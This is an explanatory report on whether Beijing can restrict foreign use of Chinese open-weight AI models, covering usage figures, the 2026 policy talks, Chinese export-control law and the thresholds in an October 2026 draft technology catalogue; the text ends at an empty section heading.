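# Whether China can restrict foreign use of its open-weight AI models

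## Open-weight models and the July 2026 talks

Most of the strongest AI models that anyone can download come from China. More than a dozen organisations there, including the start-ups DeepSeek and Z.ai and the technology group Alibaba, publish models openly, and people in other countries run them, modify them and build products on them. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials began discussing with the industry whether foreigners should continue to have access to the best of these models, and in October the government published draft export controls that would cover some of them. How well such controls could work depends on where a model is physically located when a foreigner uses it and who controls it there.

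A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the program enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the program gets good at predicting what comes next. The weights then stay fixed. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces an answer piece by piece. This requires neither the training text nor the developer, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are ordinary computer files, totaling hundreds of gigabytes for a large model, and can be copied like any others.

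An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for download, usually on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading systems, the model is closed. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford survey of the Chinese developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), counts a model as open if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Chinese officials usually call such models "open source", though many programmers reserve that term for models that also come with their training data and code, which is uncommon.

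Licences have loosened too. In 2024 Alibaba restricted some sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research, and that December DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model. For their 2025 releases both companies chose standard permissive licences (Apache 2.0 for Qwen3, the MIT licence for DeepSeek's R1), which let users pass copies on to anyone, so a new user does not have to get the model from the company that made it.

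### Who holds the weights

A company in Chicago that wants to use a DeepSeek model can go about it in three ways.

A customer can use DeepSeek's own service through its app or website. A business is more likely to connect its software through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's questions go to servers that DeepSeek controls, the answers come back, and DeepSeek keeps the weights. This is hosted access, normally the only kind offered for a closed model. The developer sees the customer's data, sets the price and can cut off an account or a whole country. The servers can be outside China. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, runs data centres in several other countries, so a model can leave China and still be under the control of the company that made it.

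The Chicago company can also go to a third-party host, a firm that has downloaded the published weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access. DeepSeek plays no part in the transaction, and under a licence like MIT's the host owes it no fee. Businesses that worry about sending data to China like this arrangement. Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese open-weight models was "limited" and went only through certified providers based in the United States, according to *China's cheap AI flood*, a post by Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows Chinese industry.

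A user can also download the weights and run them on machines it owns or rents. It can then run the model offline and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the user's own material. The result is a derivative, a new model that the user can publish, as many do. Meinhardt and colleagues report that derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. However, running a large model takes expensive chips and skilled staff, which seems to limit the practice. Some American users host Chinese models themselves, but many pay a hosting company to do it and so keep their data in the country, as Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes.

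### How much foreigners use Chinese models

Every available figure for the use of open-weight models is incomplete, because people can run the weights on any suitable machine without telling anyone.

The figure journalists cite most comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use competing models through a single account. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and providers charge for. In July 2026 CNBC reported, in paragraphs reprinted by Human Progress, that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Their share averaged 11% over the previous twelve months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

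Other reports from the same month give higher figures. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* put the share at a record of about 58%, three times its level in mid-January, and mentioned a brief 63% in the first week of July. A record below that weekly peak suggests that the 58% is an average over several weeks. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports a similar number from Bloomberg. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 46% peak in CNBC's data, unless the share jumped just after that data ended or the two counts define a US company differently. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that the share was around half by the middle of the summer.

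Worldwide, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 5 to 11 October and American models 18.97 trillion, out of 172 trillion in all, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone accounted for 41 trillion. The national totals look incomplete. They leave nearly two fifths of the traffic unassigned, and the five leading models, all Chinese, make up about 94% of the Chinese total, so the count probably includes only models near the top of the ranking. Chinese models were well ahead among those, but the exact ratio is less reliable.

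OpenRouter is also not typical of the market, since its customers lean toward independent developers, as Sinolytics points out. Token share also overstates the Chinese models' share of spending because they are much cheaper. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones (quoted in Quartz, 2026). At a 75% discount, the middle of that range, 46% of tokens would account for roughly 18% of spending.

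Corporate spending data suggest that the OpenRouter shares reflect a minority of eager adopters. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses, tracks its customers' spending on AI. In July 2026, only 6.1% of those that bought any AI paid for a model-serving platform, the kind of service that offers open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune (2026), which reported the figures, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated what American businesses buy. Businesses can also reach Chinese models in other ways, so the share using them could be higher than 6.1%.

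This traffic data does not separate requests handled by the developer's own service from those handled by third-party hosts, because OpenRouter sends requests to both. OpenRouter's national totals also combine open models with any closed ones that Chinese companies sell. The data excludes firms that run their own copies of a model.

Download counts fill that gap only roughly. According to figures collected by Meinhardt and colleagues, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. These numbers are more than a year old and predate the rise in token traffic. They are also a poor guide to the number of users, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands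 of customers, while an automated test system may download the same files every night.

Quartz reports that after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in 2026, the model's daily token volume on Vercel, an American cloud platform, grew about 27-fold in the first full week, and the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold. The US Commerce Department had put Z.ai on its trade blacklist the year before. A government that wanted to restrict foreign use of such a model would have to act before its release, because a week later many companies would already be using it.

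### What officials discussed in July

On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign use of China’s open-weight AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) drew on three anonymous people familiar with the discussions, and some of its details are better supported than others.

All three said that over the previous month the authorities had met with leading technology companies about possibly restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also said that Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, attended. Each company has both closed and open-weight models. DeepSeek is not named but may also have attended, since Potkin's wording allows for other participants. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export rules, led the meetings, and officials from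 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, attended. Potkin does not say how many sources described the two agencies' roles.

Only two of the three sources said that participants had discussed limits on "more open versions" as well as closed models. That phrase could mean a ban on publishing weights, or something milder such as a delay or a review before release. Two sources said that the scope was still under discussion and that the restrictions might apply only to future models. Potkin does not say whether these were the same two.

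A single source described the harshest measures. This person said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and had raised possible new limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

No one told Reuters that the government had made a decision. Potkin wrote that it was unclear when or whether the curbs would take effect. Reuters could not learn how they might work, though the article points to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts as a possible hint. The ministry, the planning agency and the three companies did not respond to Reuters' questions.

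The article partly explains why the subject came up. Two sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Beijing had also tightened its control over AI companies that spring. In April the state planner ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government issued broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. The talks therefore look more like part of a wider effort to keep AI technology and the companies that make it from leaving China than a sudden change in attitude toward open models.

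On 21 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that regulators under China's commerce ministry were consulting AI and chip companies on how to stop the West from acquiring the country's advanced technologies and leading start-ups. The newspaper cited two people involved in the discussions, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. According to TechRepublic's summary, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, officials were considering limits on sending training data abroad and on foreigners' downloads of the weights of the most advanced models, though customers overseas could still use those models through online services. The controls under consideration also covered chip designs. Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, adds that the measures could appear in the next revision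 of the government's export control catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

It is hard to judge how much the second report confirms the first. Both describe the commerce ministry as taking the lead, and both name Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (the Financial Times used its older name, Zhipu). But their anonymous sources may overlap, and Reuters said it could not verify the Financial Times report, according to Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*.

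The two accounts also differ in what they would mean for users. "Overseas access", the phrase in the Reuters article, could cover every route, including the developer's own app. The plan in the Financial Times would still allow access hosted by the developer but would block downloads, which third-party hosts need as much as people who run their own copies. A company with Airbnb's policy would then have no third-party host for any new model under such a rule. It could send its data to the Chinese developer, stay with an older model, or buy from another supplier. The developers might gain some paying customers who now use their models through other firms.

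A government can cut off foreign access to a closed model, as Washington showed in June 2026 when it ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so, as Potkin recounts, it disabled both models for all users worldwide. It could do this because it controlled the weights. DeepSeek, by contrast, cannot disable or recall the copies of R1 on other people's machines.

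The question of whether China can restrict foreign use of its open-weight models therefore has two parts. One is whether Beijing can stop developers in China from publishing the weights of their next models. The other is whether it can limit what people abroad do with the weights they already have.

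## The legal powers Beijing has over technology leaving China

Two sets of Chinese export rules could stop a developer from publishing its next model. One, under trade law, covers technologies listed in the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The other covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Ministry of Commerce administers both. Their licensing procedures are designed for exporters that know their foreign customers, but a developer that posts weights for anyone to download does not know who will download them.

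### The Catalogue and its licences

The Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry draw up the Catalogue with other departments, and it keeps the Catalogue jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology. A revised version of the law took effect in March 2026. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the opening article now lists protecting national sovereignty, security and development interests among the law's purposes. State Council regulations on technology imports and exports, in force since 2002, set out the procedure.

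The law firm Covington describes three classes of technology. Prohibited technology cannot be exported, restricted technology needs a licence, and anything not in the Catalogue can be exported freely, although the exporter has to register the contract. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the July 2025 version, lists both encryption for China's BeiDou navigation satellites and the making of xuan paper, a soft paper for calligraphy, as prohibited. The ministries may prohibit or restrict a technology on the same grounds, including national security, the public interest and public morality, so they have a good deal of freedom to choose between a ban and a licence.

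A company that wants to export restricted technology applies twice. The applicant must be registered in China, so a foreign buyer has to go through a Chinese subsidiary or an agent. The company first asks the commerce authorities in its province for a letter of intent, and it may not make a binding commitment to the foreign party until it has one. The regulations give officials 30 working days to decide on this request. The company then signs its contract and submits it with a list of the technical documents and proof of both parties' legal status, and officials have another 15 working days to decide on the licence. If officials meet both deadlines, the two reviews take about nine weeks in total.

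The 2020 version of the regulations lets the ministry confiscate the gains from an unlicensed export, fine the exporter one to five times that amount and withdraw its permission to trade abroad. Serious cases can lead to prosecution for smuggling or illegal business operations. A company that gives its weights away has no sale proceeds on which to base the fine, though officials could perhaps count the API revenue that a popular release brings in.

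### The dual-use rules

The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and nuclear goods as well as dual-use items, and the State Council issued a regulation on dual-use items in 2024, according to the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI. Dual-use items officially include technologies and services as well as goods, and an item qualifies if it could help increase military potential, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on export control of dual-use items* (2024). A strong general-purpose model could fit that description. But the government proposed in October 2026 to put its 23 AI technologies in the Catalogue, which suggests that it wants to handle large models mainly under the trade rules.

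The Export Control Law nevertheless gives the ministry two ways to restrict an item that is not on any control list. It can impose temporary controls for up to two years, with the approval of the country's top leadership bodies. It can also notify an exporter that a technology may endanger national security, and the exporter must then apply for a licence. In principle, such a notice could delay a single model release without a draft or public consultation.

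Penalties are heavier here. An exporter without a licence faces a fine of five to ten times the value of the illegal business. If that value is below 500,000 yuan or zero, the fine is between 500,000 and 5 million yuan, roughly $74,000 to $740,000. A free upload would fall in this lower band. Alibaba could easily pay such a fine, but it would care more about losing the right to export controlled items, a penalty the law allows in serious cases, or about its managers being prosecuted.

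The dual-use rules also reach further abroad than the trade rules, which cover technology leaving China but contain little about what a foreign recipient does with it next. According to the University of Cologne's *China's Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2026), the 2024 dual-use regulation extends to some foreign-made products that contain controlled Chinese items or were made with Chinese technology. Its drafters borrowed partly from American rules that do the same for American technology. CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026) calls this reach limited, because the ministry must first decide to apply the rules to particular destinations or recipients. The ministry went further in October 2025, when it told foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before moving certain rare-earth products between other countries, but it suspended that rule within weeks.

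Since early 2026 the ministry has increasingly forbidden anyone, anywhere, to pass Chinese dual-use items to organisations on its blacklist, according to CTILS's *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (2026). In July, for example, it added 14 European organisations, including defence companies and universities. A foreign company that supplies them with dual-use items from China risks a Chinese fine. That threat might work against a firm with an office in Shanghai, but it is hard to see how it would affect one that has never done business in China.

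The State Council widened the rules around the Export Control Law in 2026, apparently without amending the law itself. Its regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July. *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, interprets Article 13 as extending technology controls to transfers made within an investment, such as a licence to a foreign subsidiary, technical services, or technology that a company contributes in exchange for shares. Two decrees in April dealt with supply chains and with foreign laws that extend into China. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), they mostly organise and expand countermeasures that China has built up since 2020. A third change, on travel, matters more for AI developers and is discussed below.

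### Whether a public upload is an export

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that falls under a restricted entry in the Catalogue and copies the weights from its servers in China to Hugging Face. Nobody pays or signs a contract, and DeepSeek never learns who most of the downloaders are.

Under the trade rules, an export is a transfer of technology out of China "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation", in Covington's translation. The regulations give as examples the sale or licensing of patents, the transfer of trade secrets, technical services and transfers by other means. DeepSeek could argue that releasing a model free to everyone is neither trade nor investment, and that it is not cooperation because there is no partner. The licensing procedure supports this argument because it requires officials to check the contract and the recipient's legal status, and an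 open release has no contract and unknown recipients.

The opposing argument starts from the licence that comes with the files. R1's MIT licence, for example, gives permission to everyone, including people abroad. The Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which introduced the October draft, lists the kinds of export that companies must register until the new Catalogue takes effect, including the licensing of domestic technology for use abroad. On a plain reading, this covers an open licence. But companies must state the recipient, destination country and expected value of the export on the registration form. For a public upload, DeepSeek could not name the recipient, would have to list every country as the destination, and would put the value at zero.

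The ministry fairly clearly regards publishing weights as an export. In answers to the press on the same day, its spokesperson said that the core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad, and did not mention payment or a contract as a condition. The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for several kinds of technology export, listing the open-sourcing of AI technology first. Officials would have no reason to offer that licence if they thought publishing weights was not an export.

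This is good evidence of how the ministry would apply the rules, but the answers are not law and the draft is not final. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, said registration covers investments, intellectual-property deals and company acquisitions as well as ordinary technology transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). All of these involve a counterparty. No well-known Chinese case deals with published model files, so lawyers have had little guidance. A cautious developer would probably treat the upload as an export once its model is on the list, because the ministry that decides on licences also imposes the fines.

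Where a company uploads the weights could matter too. Alibaba runs ModelScope, a Chinese site much like Hugging Face. If DeepSeek posted the weights only there and a user in Chicago downloaded them, the user would be the one who moved the files out of China. DeepSeek could then argue more strongly that it had exported nothing, at least under the trade rules.

The argument that a free release is not an export would be weaker under the Export Control Law, which does not require trade, investment or cooperation. The law covers both the movement of controlled items out of China and their provision by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign ones, so a Chinese engineer who uploaded controlled weights from a laptop in Singapore could fall under it. The ministry reads "transfer" broadly here. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* reports that a June 2026 notice about strategic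 minerals listed gifts, exhibitions, exchanges, training and employment among the ways a company might unlawfully send technology abroad. The notice does not apply to AI, but a free download resembles a gift.

Putting open-weight models on the dual-use list would effectively ban their publication unless the ministry created an exception. Exporters of dual-use items must document who will use the item and for what, which is impossible for a file that anyone may copy. The ministry has more flexibility under the Catalogue, because it can treat the release of a model as an export and still approve it almost automatically.

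### Data, travel and informal pressure

Officials could also use China's Data Security Law, which singles out "core data" and "important data", whose loss or misuse could harm national security or the economy. A company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration before it sends important data abroad, and in serious cases faces a fine of up to 10 million yuan if it ignores this requirement. The law would apply directly if a developer published its training data, but it is less clear whether it applies to weights. A model does not store its training text as a readable archive, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from it, and the law leaves unclear whether weights trained on important data are themselves important data. The October draft avoids this question by listing some models according to their training data.

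One of Potkin's sources described the July idea of making leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. This would probably add little control over open releases, because a company that publishes its own weights has not leaked or stolen anything. For the offence to cover such a release, the government would first have to make publication unlawful, for example through the Catalogue, and the ordinary export penalties would then already apply.

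Beijing can restrict foreign travel by people who know how to train the next model. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that by May 2026 government agencies had begun to require some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Under a regulation published later, the commerce ministry and other departments have been able since 15 September to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they broke export-control or technology-export rules in a way that might endanger industrial or technological security. According to a commentary in a Shenzhen trade-promotion agency's August 2026 bulletin, officials need only show possible harm and can impose the ban without a time limit, whereas the regulation's other exit bans last from six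 months to three years. Anyone banned from leaving normally receives written reasons and can appeal, except where national security or a criminal investigation is involved.

For an open release, this may be a stronger deterrent than the fines, though it would not bring back files already released. A research director who approved the unlicensed upload of a restricted model might pay no fine personally but be unable to attend conferences abroad for years.

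Officials can also give companies informal instructions. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, although no published rule forbade the purchases. AI developers have good reason to comply, because they need the same agency's registration before they can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and they will need other approvals later. The ministry said in October that it had listened to the main companies before publishing its draft, so some developers probably knew roughly where the limits would be before outsiders did.

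Informal pressure is fast and can cover models that are not on any list, but it is very hard to observe from outside. If Alibaba doesn't release the weights of its next large model, officials may have asked it not to, or it may have decided that it can earn more from a closed model. The company could give the second explanation in either case.

### TikTok's algorithm

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, on 28 August, the two ministries revised the Catalogue and added "personalised information push service technology based on data analysis" to the restricted class. The description fits the software that decides which video a TikTok user sees next. The revision took effect at once, so ByteDance could no longer include the algorithm in a sale without a licence. The company said it would follow the new rules, and in September it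 applied for a licence from the commerce authorities in Beijing.

That sale never went through, partly because of American court rulings and a change of president. When ByteDance closed a deal in January 2026, under a later American law, it kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to a new American-controlled company, which was to retrain it on American users' data. The export rules were one of several influences on this outcome, so it is hard to isolate their effect. The episode shows that the ministries can add a technology to the Catalogue within weeks when a particular transaction worries them. Other changes have taken longer. The ministries published a draft revision in December 2022 and took a year to finalize it, cutting the Catalogue from 164 entries to 134, by Covington's count.

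TikTok's algorithm was easy for the ministries to control in 2020. ByteDance kept it on its own servers and could refuse to hand it over, the prospective buyers were few and well known, and no copy was already public. In 2022, while the restriction was in force, ByteDance engineers published a paper and code for Monolith, one of the company's recommendation systems. No action against that release is publicly known. Monolith was not TikTok's complete algorithm, though, and officials may simply not have thought the release important.

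### The order to undo the sale of Manus

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui 荣智慧, 2026), an article in the magazine South Reviews, describes how China prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as research or bookings by itself). The product became famous in the spring of 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation less than two weeks later. In April 2026, the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

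The Manus prohibition was the first that the government had publicly disclosed under its security review of foreign investment, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Manus belonged to a holding structure in Singapore and the Cayman Islands, but the reviewers focused on where the technology originated and how the company had moved its intellectual property offshore. Researchers at Fudan University scornfully called such moves going abroad "by taking a bath", because the company washes off its Chinese identity before a sale.

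The investment reviewers ordered the purchase undone, but Potkin's sources said that the authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control rules. As Rong interprets the rules that followed, the investment regulation governs what companies do with their people and shares, and the Catalogue defines which technologies they must protect.

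The Manus case showed that a company can't escape Beijing's reach by moving its head office. A start-up founded in China that moved to Singapore to publish its models freely could expect questions about where its engineers had trained them. But the reviewers succeeded with Manus because they had a transaction to reverse. Meta could give the company back, and Manus could resume work under its own name. The order could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned about the agent, and a similar order could not recall the weights of an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

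## Which models the October 2026 draft would cover

Well before the ministries produced their draft, Chinese legal scholars were debating which models developers should be free to publish. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a May 2026 roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers for open-source technology. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or its developers could open it in a limited way under strict supervision.

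Huang Li, another scholar, went further in a 2026 article and proposed a list of models whose weights no one may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang sorts models by the harm someone could do with them, while Chen sorts technology by its strategic importance, so a mid-sized model that is unusually good at breaking into software would belong on Huang's list even if it did not count as strategic technology.

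Announcement No. 48 partly follows these proposals. The commerce ministry told the press that the easier procedures it planned for some exports reflected the idea of "tiered management", the scholars' term. Models below the draft's thresholds would stay out of the Catalogue and need no licence. The strongest models would go in the restricted class, roughly where Chen wanted them. But the ministry has promised automatic licences for open releases, so publishing a frontier model could require little more than the notice Chen proposed for basic technology. The draft is also milder than Huang's list, because it would restrict, not prohibit, AI technology for finding vulnerabilities.

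### The entries that concern models

The draft's annex has 23 AI entries, on large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes several with their codes, which end in X for restricted technology (*xianzhi*, restrict) and J for prohibited technology (*jinzhi*, forbid). These are the entries that matter most for models:

| Technology | Class | What the entry covers |
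|---|---|---|
| Core large-model technology, including weights (266504X) | Restricted | Models that meet any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten at the time of export |
| Models trained on core data (266501J) | Prohibited | Models of any size |
| Models trained on important data | Restricted | Models of any size, with an allowance of 0.1% |
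| Advanced agents (266505X) | Restricted | Thresholds of 20 steps per task, 60 agents working at once and 200 tools |
| Agents for sensitive state uses | Prohibited | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery | Restricted | Technology for finding flaws in software |
| AI-driven malicious code | Prohibited | Technology for generating and mutating malicious code |

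A large model would need a licence if it met any one of the three tests, so a model that ranked in the top ten would need one whatever its parameter count. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the parameter test in its summary, which could give the impression that smaller models are exempt.

The core-data entry prohibits the export of "large models that provide services after training on our country's core data". Core data is the narrowest class in the Data Security Law, and a developer that trains on web pages, books and code is unlikely to have much of it. The entry probably matters more to companies that build models for a power grid or a defence contractor. Read literally, "provide services" would exclude a model that its developer published but never operated, though officials seem very unlikely to accept that reading.

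Important data is a wider class, and regional and sectoral authorities decide what belongs in it. It typically includes high-precision maps and large collections of health records. The 0.1% allowance appears to let important data make up that share of the training material, which would be a large amount for a large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 14.8 billion tokens, or roughly 100,000 books. A developer slightly over the limit could get back under it by adding ordinary web text.

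Outsiders could rarely check compliance with either data rule, because few developers publish their training data. The ministry's spokesperson said that during the registration period companies must decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. On 23 October the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, Token Runner reports. MiniMax had either concluded that an entry covered those models or registered them to be safe.

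The thresholds for agents are hard to apply to published weights. An agent combines a model with software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a task. How many agents run at once depends on that software and on the available computers, so the same weights could serve one agent or a thousand. A company that publishes only weights could reasonably argue that it has exported a model, not an agent. That argument is weaker if the developer has trained the model to manage other agents. Moonshot AI said in January 2026 that its open-weight Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 agents, above the draft's figure of 60. Token Runner's account also leaves unclear whether an agent has to meet all three thresholds or only one.

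The prohibition on agents covers those "specifically or mainly" for sensitive state uses, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A general-purpose open-weight model would therefore probably fall outside this entry, even if an army later built an agent on it.

### Training operations

The compute test counts the arithmetic that goes into training a model. The threshold, 10²⁶, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Developers do not always publish their totals, but outsiders can estimate them with a rule of thumb that OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020:

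training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token. For each token, the model multiplies each active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training takes about four more, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter.

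Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), one thirtieth of the draft's threshold.

Chip records can be used to check such an estimate. DeepSeek said that V3's main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the estimated total by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, a plausible rate for a large training run. Chinese officials could ask a developer for the same records if they doubted its declared total.

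At V3's pace, a company with 10,000 H800s would need about eleven months to reach 10²⁶. Newer chips would be faster, but Chinese developers are short of every kind of chip. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Many Chinese models will therefore probably reach the parameter or ranking threshold before the compute threshold.

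The formula works well for the main training run, but it can miss much of the computation that follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and the developer adjusts the weights according to how well each attempt went. Generating these attempts takes a lot of computation. Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. A model near the threshold could fall on either side of it, depending on whether officials count this computation.

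Whether the draft covers a model could also depend on where one model ends and the next begins. If DeepSeek used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and the same amount again to turn it into an improved version, only the sum would be above the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer could also train a very large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one for publication, a method called distillation. The smaller model might take a tenth of the computation and keep much of the ability. It would be well under the threshold unless the rules also counted the large model's training.

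### Total parameters

The parameter test is easier to apply because anyone with the files can count the parameters. But the count is a poor measure of a model's capability, especially for the design that most large Chinese models use.

In this design, called mixture of experts, the developer divides much of the network into many parts called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token largely determines how much computation each token takes.

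By comparison, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times V3's total. V3 therefore has more parameters but used far less training compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than Llama on most tasks, which could not have been predicted with confidence from either parameter count or training compute.

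Some open-weight models already exceed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and was the world's largest open-weight model when it came out in July, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). A version with a third fewer experts would have about 1.9 trillion, which is below the threshold. It would probably store somewhat less knowledge, but it could use the same amount of computation per token. Developers can choose the number of experts in their next model to stay below the threshold, and several new models with about 1.9 trillion parameters would suggest that some had done so.

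The test also applies only to the models that the fewest people can run. At one byte per parameter, a common format, 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes of memory, more than many servers with eight AI chips have. A large hosting company can connect several servers, but a small firm or a criminal group would have more trouble. A size limit makes some sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep its best technology from rich competitors. It does much less to prevent misuse by small groups, which would prefer a compact model.

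### A place in the global top ten

The ranking test covers models that have reached "a globally leading level". A note in the annex defines this as ranking in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export, according to Token Runner.

This test has an advantage over the two fixed numbers, which will become outdated as models grow. The ministry has said it will remove technologies from the Catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but that requires a revision, whereas a model's ranking changes as better models are released. A model that was among the best in the spring may be fifteenth by autumn, and its developer could then publish it without a licence, provided it was also below the other two thresholds.

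A top-ten cutoff also makes a developer's legal position depend on what its competitors do. Suppose Alibaba finishes a model that ranks ninth, and two American companies release better ones the following week. Alibaba's model is now eleventh, though it is unchanged. If Alibaba expected those releases, it could wait for them before releasing its own model. A model could also move up if higher-ranked ones were withdrawn. When Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos in June, models ranked just below the top ten might have entered it if the evaluators had removed those two from their lists.

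The date of export matters for the same reason. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, so outside testers had eleven days to rank the model before anyone could download it. If a developer uploaded the weights on the day of release, officials might have only the developer's own scores, and would have to rely on those or wait for independent ones. A company that wanted to avoid the licence would therefore have a reason to publish quickly and be modest about its results.

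The draft's coverage would also depend on which evaluations count. Cheung and Wang report that Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for frontend coding, which deals with what users see on a website. Officials would have to decide whether first place on one specialised leaderboard is enough or whether a model needs a high average over many subjects. Some leaderboards also list several versions of the same model. If each version took up a place, two or three American companies could fill most of the top ten, and fewer Chinese models would need a licence. The word "mainstream" would give officials considerable discretion over these questions.

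A top-ten model would need a licence even if it had 1.9 trillion parameters and modest training compute. Keeping a model below the parameter and compute thresholds would therefore help a developer only if the model ranked outside the top ten, or soon would. The thresholds would also cover large models that perform less well, and would keep a large model restricted after better models had pushed it out of the top ten.

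### The same figure in an American rule

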